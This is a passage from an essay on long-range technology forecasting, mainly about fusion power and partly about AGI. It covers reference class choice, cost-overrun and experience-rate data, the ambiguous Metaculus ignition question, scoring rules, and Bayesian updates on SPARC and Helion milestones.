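A case belongs to many classes, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. The frequencies don't show which class to use, and philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For fusion power, the narrowest class is fusion power itself, which has no finished cases. The next class to try could be fission plants or fusion experiments. Neither contains the other, so Reichenbach's advice doesn't help us choose between them.

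The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that everyone who uses probabilities has the problem of choosing a class, not only people who define probability as a frequency, because any probability depends on what we take as given. On his view, "the chance of a fusion plant by 2040" is incomplete until the forecaster adds a condition such as "given that it is a nuclear project" or "given what we know about magnets".

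*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class when a forecaster makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can try different ways of grouping them and see which predicts best. Forecasters cannot do this for fusion or AGI, because each will arrive only once.

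Risk analysts also have to choose a class when a type of project is rare. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) compared cost overruns at nuclear storage projects with those at other nuclear projects, found similar distributions for overruns up to 300 percent, and pooled the data. This is a sensible way to enlarge a small class, but it requires at least a few finished projects of the new kind to compare with the old. It can't yet be applied to fusion power plants, because none has been finished.

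### Four classes for fusion

Construction projects have the best data. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare estimated and actual costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types, after removing inflation. These are seven of the types:

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
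| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Fossil thermal power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

A fusion plant handles radioactive material, like a fission plant, and uses heat to make electricity, like a coal plant. If its budget is $5 billion, its estimated final cost is $11 billion using the nuclear row and $5.9 billion using the fossil row. So the reference class problem comes up even within a single database.

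Nuclear projects also take 65 percent longer than planned, according to Flyvbjerg's 2023 book, as quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Researchers at Boston University found that the average energy project costs 40 percent more than expected and takes almost two years longer, with nuclear plants the worst. With a 65 percent overrun, a fusion plant that should take six years to build would take about ten. A plant promised for the early 2030s would then be finished in the middle or later 2030s, a much smaller correction than the joke about fusion suggests.

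The main reason is that Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to build. David Rose's 1968 forecast was for a technology that nobody knew how to build, so its error includes decades of research that a construction database doesn't cover. The database also leaves out projects abandoned before they go live, and its data come from organisations that keep good records, which probably manage projects better than most. Both biases make the overruns look smaller than they are.

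AGI fits this class badly. It would be an information technology project, but no company has an agreed specification and a fixed budget for it, so we can't measure an overrun. The row still shows how an average can mislead. Fewer than one in five of these projects went more than 50 percent over budget, yet the average overrun was 73 percent because a few overruns were enormous.

If we class fusion with energy technologies, the obvious precedent is fission, but we still have to choose which event in fusion's history matches which event in fission's. Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942, and a Soviet plant at Obninsk sent power to a grid in 1954, less than twelve years later. Adding the same interval to December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility first achieved a gain above 1, gives 2034 for fusion power on a grid. But fission also took nine years to get from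 the first bomb to the grid, and adding nine years to the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952 gives 1961.

There are only a few fusion experiments to compare, and they vary widely. According to ChinaTalk's *Fusion's DeepSeek Moment?*, SPARC's budget was $400 million in 2018 and about $500 million when the machine was 65 percent complete, an overrun of 25 percent. The National Ignition Facility opened seven years late at nearly twice its budget, and ITER is 18 years behind the schedule for its redesign. These machines tend to get built, but the length of their delays is unpredictable.

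One response to such variety is to trust a builder's own record. ChinaTalk accepts the Chinese company Energy Singularity's $420 million estimate for its next tokamak because the company built its last one on time and under budget. That narrows the class to a single case, too few for the reliable statistics that Reichenbach asked for. The next machine would also cost about 26 times as much as the last, which cost $16 million.

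The fourth class is inventions that people have promised for a long time. It is the one behind the joke, and the answers can now be put side by side:

| Class | Record | What it implies for fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear construction | Projects run 65% longer than planned | A build planned for six years takes ten |
| Energy technologies | Fission took under 12 years from chain reaction to grid | A plant around 2034, or long ago |
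| Fusion experiments | From two to 18 years late | Machines get built, late |
| Long-promised inventions | None has arrived | Perhaps never |

Most of these records describe single projects, but fusion arrives when the first of many projects succeeds. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that pessimists focus on a single route and show that it will probably fail, although a technology needs only one of its possible routes to work. If ten fusion designs each have an independent 10 percent chance of working by 2040, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will.

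Fusion designs don't succeed or fail independently, because most need materials that survive neutrons. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody solves the materials problem, and that each of ten designs then has a 20 percent chance of working. Each design has a 10 percent chance overall, and the chance that at least one works is 45 percent, compared with 65 percent if the designs were independent. That is still far higher than the chance for any single design, so a record of individual failures can make a whole field look worse than it is.

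### Inventions that left the list

The record of long-promised inventions has a worse fault. People call an invention "always 30 years away" only until it works, so the list of such inventions contains only failures, however often long-promised inventions succeed.

Suppose that experts in 1951 had named 100 inventions they expected in about 30 years, and that 60 of them existed by 2026. Someone who lists today's overdue inventions will include only the other 40 and find a success rate of zero, even though the rate for the original 100 is 60 percent.

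The 60 percent isn't the right figure for fusion either, because fusion is among the other 40 percent. We'd want to know how many of the inventions still missing after 75 years arrived in the next ten. To find out, a researcher would have to follow every item on an old list of promised inventions, including the forgotten ones. The eleven achievements that Davidson used to set a starting probability for AGI all succeeded, so that sample leaves out the failures.

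Powered flight is one invention that left the list of overdue inventions. Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France in 1908 that ten years earlier people had almost abandoned hope of flying. Flight would have been on the list in 1901 and off it a few years later. Electric rocket propulsion, which Turchi's colleagues used to joke about, also dropped off.

The nuclear chain reaction was achieved too quickly to join the list of long-promised inventions. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of it in 1933, supposedly the morning after Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atom, had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Fermi achieved it nine years later. So long-promised inventions do sometimes arrive, and some inventions arrive before anyone has promised them for long, but we can't work out from these facts how often either happens.

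### What Fermi's ten percent shows

Writers on AI risk use the same stories for a different purpose. In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord cites Rutherford, Fermi and Wright to argue that we should not bet our lives on eminent scientists who call a technology impossible or distant. Yudkowsky made a similar argument earlier with the same cases. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird agrees with much of their conclusion but thinks the cases support it less clearly than Ord and Yudkowsky suggest.

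Fermi's forecast is the most interesting because he gave a number. In 1939 he told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When asked what he meant, he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent isn't remote if it means we may die of it.

If Fermi meant ten percent, he may not have made a mistake, because things to which a good forecaster gives a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten. We would need many more of his forecasts to tell. Aird explains that the other cases are complicated too. Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, and Rutherford may even have been trying to hide a possible weapon. Wright's remark to his brother that flight was 50 years away was private, and the evidence for it is a speech he gave in 1908, when he had a reason to tell a good story. The remark could also have been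 an expression of frustration rather than a forecast.

Aird's more important objection is about how we came to hear of the cases. One surprise can be strong evidence if we didn't go looking for it. Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that the events Fermi called "ten percent" really happen half the time, and an 80 percent chance that his forecasts are accurate. After the chain reaction, the chance that he was too pessimistic rises to 56 percent. But writers remember this forecast because it looks like a failure. If experts had made 10,000 forecasts about technology and 99 percent of them were right, a writer who needed three or four failures would still have 100 to choose from.

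One reader argued that a forecast that listeners misunderstand is as dangerous as a wrong one, since anyone who heard "remote possibility" would have been unprepared. That is a fair objection to relying on experts' words, but the remedy is to ask for numbers, as somebody did with Fermi. Another reader argued that even hand-picked cases count when they come from a small set. If only 100 technologies have been really important, and flight and nuclear weapons both surprised almost everyone, then at least 2 percent of important technologies have done so.

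An economist might say that this reply seems right if what counts as "important" is decided before anyone looks for surprises. The reply gives a low minimum.

These stories are good evidence against complete confidence that fusion power or AGI is far away. They don't show how often confident experts are wrong, or that the two technologies are close. Fermi's doubt was about whether a chain reaction was possible, which is closer to doubts about AGI than to doubts about fusion, since physicists have already fused nuclei.

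### Reference class tennis

Because a technology fits many reference classes, people can keep answering one comparison with another. One person says that fusion will be like nuclear construction, another replies that it will be like wartime aircraft production, and neither has a reason the other must accept. This is usually called reference class tennis, and Yudkowsky has complained about it for years. He worries that people pick the class that gives the answer they want and then claim that good forecasting practice supports it.

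In 2021 Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using the term "outside view" because they used it for too many different things. It originally meant forecasting from the statistics of similar cases, but he had heard people apply it to extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. He had also heard people call Cotra's biological anchors model both an outside view and an inside view (a forecast based on the details of the case).

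He objected to people using one method's good experimental results to defend the others. He had no objection to reference classes themselves, or to most of the other methods. Somebody who says "on the outside view, AGI is far off" may be relying on a dataset or only on a feeling that AGI is weird. If they have to name the method, listeners can at least ask which class they used and why.

Yudkowsky doubted that changing the words would help, since people would then call everything reference class forecasting. Under the test he proposed, a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the cases in the class more than those cases differ from each other. In the experiments that support the outside view, people made predictions such as how late they would buy Christmas presents this year, based on how late they had bought them in earlier years.

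Fusion power fails this test for most classes that have good data. Fission plants, for example, resemble one another more than any of them resembles a tokamak. Widening the class to all large energy projects would include fusion, but those projects range from solar farms that come in on budget to reactors that cost several times their estimates, so the class would be of little use for prediction. AGI fails even more clearly, because no earlier technology could do most intellectual work as well as people. The comparisons can still be useful, but only as analogies with wide margins of error.

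One of Kokotajlo's critics defended the outside view by pointing out that good forecasters managed in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's political forecasting tournaments, even though they could always have chosen among many reference classes. The critic also argued that people reason so badly from detailed models of complicated events that a reference class can be rough and still be an improvement.

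He gave the example of people who had argued that AI was reaching the intelligence of an insect just as computers were reaching the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should follow once computers matched a human brain. But Moravec had written in his 1980s book that AI had recently reached insect level, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same milestone in the 1970s. Clever people have had this impression at quite different times, which is a good reason to distrust it now, even for somebody who can't find the error.

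This is a strong case for using reference classes to check an argument, but a weaker one for using them to predict a date. Tetlock's forecasters also got answers to their questions fairly soon, so they could learn which classes worked.

### A class built from causes

Another way to choose a class is to identify what made earlier technologies succeed or fail and see which of those causes the new one shares. In a 2026 article in *Nature Energy*, Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich used this approach to estimate fusion's experience rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time its total installed capacity doubles.

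Nobody can measure fusion's experience rate yet, so Tang and colleagues looked at traits that go with high or low rates in other technologies. Developments Today's *A new warning for fusion's future economics* lists three: the size of a unit, the complexity of the design, and the need to customise it for each site. Solar panels are small, simple and all alike, and their costs have fallen fast. Fission plants are large, complex and often different from one another. Tang and colleagues interviewed fusion experts from companies and public institutions, and used their answers to rate fusion on each trait. They rated it as large and complex, with less need for customisation than fission but more than solar. From this they inferred an experience rate of 2 to 8 percent.

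If the rate is r, the cost after k doublings is (1 − r)^k of the original. The number of doublings that halves the cost is therefore

k = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − r).

| Technology | Experience rate | Doublings to halve the cost | Growth in total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 23% | 2.7 | 6-fold |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 20% | 3.1 | 9-fold |
| Onshore wind | 12% | 5.4 | 43-fold |
| Fusion, upper estimate | 8% | 8.3 | About 320-fold |
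| Fusion, lower estimate | 2% | 34.3 | About 21 billion-fold |
| Fission | 2% | 34.3 | About 21 billion-fold |

If fusion starts with one 400-megawatt plant, the size planned for ARC, and its cost falls 8 percent with each doubling of capacity, the cost would halve when the world has about 127 gigawatts of fusion, roughly a third of today's fission capacity. At 2 percent, it would halve only after fusion had grown to hundreds of thousands of times the capacity of all the world's power stations, so in practice never. After ten doublings, when fusion would be about as large as fission is now, costs would have fallen by 57 percent at the higher rate and 18 percent at the lower.

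Tang said in *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, that there was "a large discrepancy" between these rates and earlier assumptions. If he is right, many energy models assume that fusion will become cheap too soon. But the forecast is about a commercial plant and doesn't help predict when the first demonstration plant will open, because learning from repeated construction begins only after that.

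Flyvbjerg and colleagues give a similar explanation for the cost overruns they report. They argue that projects go well when builders repeat a standard unit, as solar farms do with solar cells, and badly when each project is a one-off. Two groups using different data, one studying overruns and the other falling costs, have thus reached much the same warning about large, complicated plants, which is better support than either would be alone. However, Flyvbjerg and colleagues test the pattern on the same table of projects in which they point it out, so new projects would be a fairer test.

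A class based on causes is harder to pick just because it suits the forecaster, since anyone who disputes it has to argue about the cause. But choosing one still takes judgement. Solar panels are small, simple and standardised, and fission plants are none of these, so it is hard to know which trait matters most. The answer could make a great difference for fusion, because a company may be able to standardise a large, complex machine but can't easily make it simple. Safety rules may also explain part of fission's poor record, and fusion could face less strict ones.

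The ratings are based on experts' opinions about plants that haven't been built. Developments Today notes that they also cover only magnetic and laser fusion. These two approaches get most of the money, but a smaller or simpler design might improve faster.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which plans to build many copies of ARC, uses a more flattering set of comparisons. CFS's *Scaling from research to reality* plans the company's growth to 2050 by looking at "related efforts that have yielded results", such as Tesla, which doubled its car production in a year, and American aircraft production in the Second World War, which grew by 120 percent a year. This is the selection effect in reverse, since it deliberately leaves out efforts that yielded nothing. The examples do show that fast growth is possible, and growth matters as much as the experience rate. At an 8 percent rate, the cost would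 halve in a little over eight years if total fusion capacity doubled every year, but in more than forty if it doubled every five years. However, a power plant takes years to build on site, while factories produce cars and aircraft in large numbers.

A slow fall in cost would also matter less if the first plants were already cheap enough. Forecasters can examine that without a reference class, by working from a plant's own costs and revenue. A framework described in Physics World's *Researchers propose economic Q metric for judging fusion power plant viability* divides the money a plant earns by the money it uses up. Like scientific gain, this "economic Q" has to exceed 1. The inputs include construction costs, how efficiently the plant turns fusion power into something it can sell, and how long its components last. Dennis Whyte, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology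 who helped develop the framework, says it works for a reactor of any size.

Building a forecast from separate inputs avoids the need to decide whether a fusion plant as a whole is more like a fission reactor or a coal plant, but the forecaster still has to choose a reference class for one of the inputs. Nobody has run a fusion plant long enough to know how long its components last, so the forecaster has to estimate that, probably from fission reactors and materials tests.

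## Forecasts that take decades to check

A forecaster who picks a bad reference class for an election finds out on election night and can pick a better one next time. For fusion power or AGI, the wait may be 30 years. Someone who makes their first 30-year forecast at 35 learns the result at 65, with little time left to apply the lesson.

Such forecasts also produce very few results. Suppose we want to know whether events that a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time or only half the time. With 25 independent events, chance alone typically moves the observed share by about 10 percentage points, so a 20-point difference would be barely detectable. A weather forecaster gets 25 results in less than a month, while someone making 30-year forecasts one after another would need 750 years.

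Asking many people at once helps less than we might hope, because they read the same experts and one another. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only about as good as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For 25 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Writers who repeat whichever version of the fusion joke is current probably have errors at least that similar.

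Some forecasts are also worded too vaguely to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts that his employer, Open Philanthropy, could learn from, and found many with this problem. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't say how accurate a reliable one would be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if data is missing. A 1980 forecast said 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found figures only for other years. Muehlhauser also found no sign that the organisers of even the best-known forecasting exercises had gone back to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard.

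### The ignition question

Fusion forecasters ran into the wording problem within two and a half years. In July 2020, Mati_Roy (2020) asked Metaculus users *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* and left the question open until 2100. 138 people made forecasts. Their final median was March 21, 2024, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2022 to April 2028.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) first passed a gain of 1 on December 5, 2022, and the government announced it on December 13, according to Nuclear News' *Current and former LLNL staffers plan for inertial fusion energy* (2022). Three days after the announcement, Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous". The event had apparently happened more than a year before the median forecast date, but nobody could determine when.

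The most likely reason is that physicists use two definitions of ignition, one based on self-heating and the other on a gain above 1, and NIF met them 16 months apart. Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of Livermore's fusion programme, favoured the first, which NIF met on August 8, 2021. In Cartlidge (2022), *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate*, he says the shot satisfied nine versions of the Lawson criterion, the standard condition for self-heating, and so showed ignition "without ambiguity". He called passing a gain of 1 "the next public relations event", though he still wanted to reach it.

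The other definition, from the US National Academies, requires a gain above 1, which the August 2021 shot did not reach. Wurzel and Hsu point out that John Lawson, after whom the criterion is named, was originally working out what a useful reactor would need, and he concluded that it would need an energy gain of 2. Someone who used that threshold could defend a third date, later than the other two.

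The forecasters' median was 31 months too late by the first definition and 15 months too late by the second. They put a quarter of their probability on dates before September 2022, which had already passed when the question closed. Some of them presumably thought the 2021 shot might count, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

Metaculus' *When will a fusion reactor reach the following energy gain (Q) milestones?* uses levels of gain instead of the word "ignition". In about September 2025, its medians, shown in a listing beside Mati_Roy's old question, were July 2037 for a scientific gain of 5 and October 2043 for a "wall-plug" gain of 1, which compares the fusion energy with the electricity the machine draws. Using numbers is an improvement, but the gain still has to be defined. Cartlidge reports that the August 2021 shot had a gain of 0.72 relative to the laser energy and 5.8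 relative to the energy the fuel capsule absorbed.

### What would count as AGI

AGI forecasts will be harder to judge. Muehlhauser lists a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in 2000. He asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that outperformed people at chess. The forecast came true in 1997 if chess is enough, but it failed if the machine also had to hold a conversation.

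People can likewise agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. If AGI is defined loosely, as an AI that does most intellectual work as well as people, some can argue that it is here because models finish software tasks lasting many hours, while others can argue that it isn't because the same models do worse on messier work. AI has clearly not met the much stricter definition in the large surveys of AI researchers, which covers every task, including physical ones.

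Forecasting that a technology will exist is also different from forecasting that people will commonly use it. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, would mark a forecast that flying cars will exist by 2010 as fulfilled, because somebody had built one. It would mark a forecast that they would be commonplace by then as unfulfilled. The difference is about as large between an AI that can do a job in a laboratory and one that has taken over the job in most offices.

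The dispute over ignition was short because NIF had met both definitions by December 2022, leaving only the date in dispute. The definitions of AGI may be much further apart. In the 2018 conference survey, the median dates for AI to reach 90 and 99 percent of paid tasks were 25 years apart, so people who use different thresholds could still disagree about whether AGI has arrived about 25 years after AI meets the lower one.

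The Forecasting Research Institute's survey deals with this by asking whether most of its panel will agree that AI has met a numerical standard. This allows the question to be resolved, though the answer will depend on who is on the panel by then. Settling the definition early also helps, because people can have a stake in which one is used. Hurricane worked for the laboratory that his definition favoured. Executives of AI companies may likewise prefer a definition that AI has just met, and people who have long called AGI distant may prefer one that it hasn't met.

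### How well old forecasts have done

Two studies of technology forecasts seem to contradict each other. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, and that only 14 percent of those for more than ten years ahead were right. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti quoted that figure but gave the forecasts they assessed an average score of 76 percent.

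Much of the gap probably comes from how the forecasts were scored. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right if the event missed the predicted date, early or late, by no more than 30 percent of the predicted wait. David Rose's 1968 forecast of fusion power had a midpoint of 30 years, so it would have counted as right if fusion power had arrived in any year from 1989 to 2007. Forecasts up to ten years ahead were counted as right 38 or 39 percent of the time.

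Kott and Perconti, of the US Army's research laboratory, took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology would exist by then, and could give part marks, such as a half for a forecast that was half true. A tested prototype anywhere in the world was enough, no matter how early it had arrived. By this standard, a single demonstration plant would make a fusion forecast true.

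Kott and Perconti also removed conditions from forecasts before grading them. If a writer had said that a weapon might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they graded the forecast as if it said the weapon would be available by then. This method would count the 1976 fusion plan's date of 1998 simply as a miss, although Congress never provided the money the plan depended on. Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that appeared without being predicted, which they regard as an important gap.

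In both studies, forecasts about computing did better than others. In Kott and Perconti's set, forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The worst category, weapons aimed at visible targets, scored 0.50. But its nine statements include two pairs of near-opposites, such as that aircraft will carry powerful lasers and that they won't, so a low score was almost certain.

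Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found the same pattern in a 1967 list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought very likely by 2000. Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and counted it as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate by this measure, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and forecasters could see it.

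AI forecasts seem to deserve more trust than fusion forecasts when they extend an existing trend, such as the price of a given level of AI performance. The case for trusting them more is weaker for AGI. The most successful computing forecasts, such as "pervasive business use of computers", predicted more of something that businesses already had. In the same decade, John McCarthy hoped to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years, but did not. Fusion also had a steady trend until the triple product stopped rising in the 1990s.

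Only about 45 percent of the 100 forecasts on Albright's list passed overall, although Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers a kinder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener meant only that each innovation had a good chance. He rejects it because they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour. If he is right, they were far more overconfident than ordinary people answering general knowledge questions.

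Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This suggests that a plasma physicist's belief that fusion plants are possible deserves more weight than the physicist's date for them. They also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, as did Mullins, whose study covered economics and population as well as technology. Fusion looks quite different, since nearly all of its failed dates were too early. However, Mullins's study leaves out the worst cases of optimism, because it measures error as the gap between the forecast date and the date the event occurred, and an overdue technology has not yet occurred. Mullins also had the time and data to verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and the unverified ones may well differ from the rest.

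None of these forecasters gave probabilities that anyone could score, but the people Philip Tetlock questioned did. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. After the 25 years had passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

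The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 90 percent for something that never happens scores 0.81. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Giving the base rate every time would have scored about 0.08. Specialists were wrong 23 percent of the time when they put the chance above half, and other forecasters were wrong 45 percent of the time. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092), and everyone's errors grew faster as the forecasts got longer.

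Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which sceptics had called impossible. Tetlock and colleagues claim no more than that. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, the samples were tiny, and people spent about a minute on each country. The specialists' advantage is encouraging for fusion, where knowing which machines are under construction helps in the same way as knowing which countries have weapons programmes. But each specialist judged about twenty countries, most of which never changed, whereas fusion and AGI are one case each. Specialists in borders also couldn't have known in 1997 that their expertise wouldn't help.

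### Testing a forecast before its date

We can learn something sooner by checking milestones. Cartlidge's 2022 article quotes Michael Campbell of the University of Rochester, who thought NIF could reach a gain of 1 in two to five years. NIF did so within months. Campbell also expected commercial plants no earlier than mid-century. The early success gives us little reason to change that date, because he thought such plants would need a gain of 50 to 100.

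Reaching a fusion milestone can still leave commercial power years away. Steven Cowley expects a pilot plant by the late 2030s but a commercial one only around mid-century, and TechSpot quotes him as wanting to keep the difference between them "very clear in our mind".

Suppose we give a fusion pilot plant a 60 percent chance of opening by 2040. If it does, we give a commercial plant a 50 percent chance of opening by 2050; otherwise we give it no chance. The overall chance of a commercial plant by 2050 is then 30 percent. If the pilot plant opens on time, that chance rises only to 50 percent, because doubts about cost and reliability remain.

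Milestones are weaker evidence for AGI because nobody knows which ones an AI has to pass on the way. If a model would pass some new test 95 percent of the time when AGI is near and 80 percent of the time when it is far, a pass multiplies the odds that AGI is near by only 1.19. A failure would divide those odds by four, but models tend to start passing new tests before anyone can conclude from the failures that AGI is far.

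Conditional questions separate disagreements that a single date mixes together. Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10%* (2024) concerns fusion's share of the world's energy five years after AGI arrives. The median of 35 forecasters was 12 percent. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still compare their answers. But somebody will have to decide when AGI arrived, so the question could end as the ignition question did. Metaculus has also scheduled the answer for January 2036, so the full five years will have passed only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. If the condition is never met, a conditional forecast can't be tested.

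A forecast given as a probability distribution can start losing credibility long before its median date. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance that the first 100-megawatt fusion plant would open before late July 2033. A company might instead give 90 percent for the same date. If no plant has opened by then, Metaculus forecasters will have given that outcome 75 percent and the company 10 percent, so someone who had trusted both equally should then put 88 percent on the Metaculus forecast. If a plant has opened, they should put 78 percent on the company's forecast. The result in 2033 can't help readers choose between forecasters who agree about the next few years but disagree about the 2040s.

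How we score such forecasts also matters when the probabilities are small. Suppose one sceptic gives an early plant a 5 percent chance of opening, another gives it 0.1 percent, and the plant opens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.90 and almost 1.00. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives them 3.0 and 6.9. Tetlock and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score for rare events with large consequences because it discourages people from dismissing such events.

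They also suggest that opposing schools of thought make a "Bayesian reputational bet", an agreement beforehand on how much each possible result should change their minds. Fusion has two good candidates for such a bet.

### SPARC and Helion as tests

One is whether SPARC reaches a gain above 1. Commonwealth Fusion plans to attempt this some time after first plasma, but Shankland gives no date. A forecast without a deadline could never be proved wrong, so the example below uses the end of 2030.

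The other is whether Helion supplies Microsoft with fusion power in 2028. Helion says the target reflects its work on seven prototypes, although it missed an earlier date for net electricity. The date is firm, but what counts as supplying power is only loosely defined. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most. He told the Financial Times that nobody can sell such bursts, TechSpot reports. If Helion sent a few seconds of current to the grid in December 2028, it could claim to have kept its promise, and its critics could disagree. A bet should specify a result such as the plant producing more electricity than it uses over a whole month.

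The table starts from the 30 percent chance of a commercial plant by 2050. For each test, it also uses the chance of success if a commercial plant is coming by 2050 and the chance if one isn't. All these numbers are examples, and readers can substitute their own.

| Result | Chance if a commercial plant comes by 2050 | Chance if it doesn't | New chance of a commercial plant by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
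| SPARC passes a gain of 1 by the end of 2030 | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| SPARC doesn't | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Helion supplies Microsoft in 2028 | 15% | 2% | 76% |
| Helion doesn't | 85% | 98% | 27% |

If SPARC succeeds, Bayes' rule gives (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or 39 percent. The other rows use the same formula.

SPARC will probably succeed on these numbers, so success would raise the forecast by only nine points, while failure would cut it by two-thirds. Hardly anyone outside Helion should expect it to succeed in 2028, so a miss would barely change the forecast, while a success would change it a great deal. The most likely combination is that SPARC succeeds and Helion misses. If the two results are otherwise independent, this has a 64 percent chance of happening and would raise the chance of a commercial plant by six points, to 36 percent.

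The most debatable number is the 60 percent chance that SPARC passes even if fusion plants never pay, because their walls wear out or they cost too much. Phil Snyder, who heads plasma physics at Commonwealth Fusion, told Shankland that a gain above 1 "is not an extremely difficult milestone" because SPARC aims for more than 10. If he is right, SPARC would probably pass even in that case. With 85 percent in place of 60, success would raise the forecast only from 30 to 31 percent, and failure would lower it only to 22 percent. The more confident the company is that SPARC will pass, the less it should expect that success to persuade people who doubt the economics.

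Someone who thinks confining the plasma is the main obstacle would choose a number well below 60 percent and would learn much more from a success. Writing that number down before SPARC starts is better, because afterwards a supporter can call the result decisive and a sceptic can say everybody expected it. The reason for a failure would matter too. A broken magnet that takes two years to replace would be a delay, but a plasma that loses heat much faster than the models predict would also cast doubt on the design of ARC.
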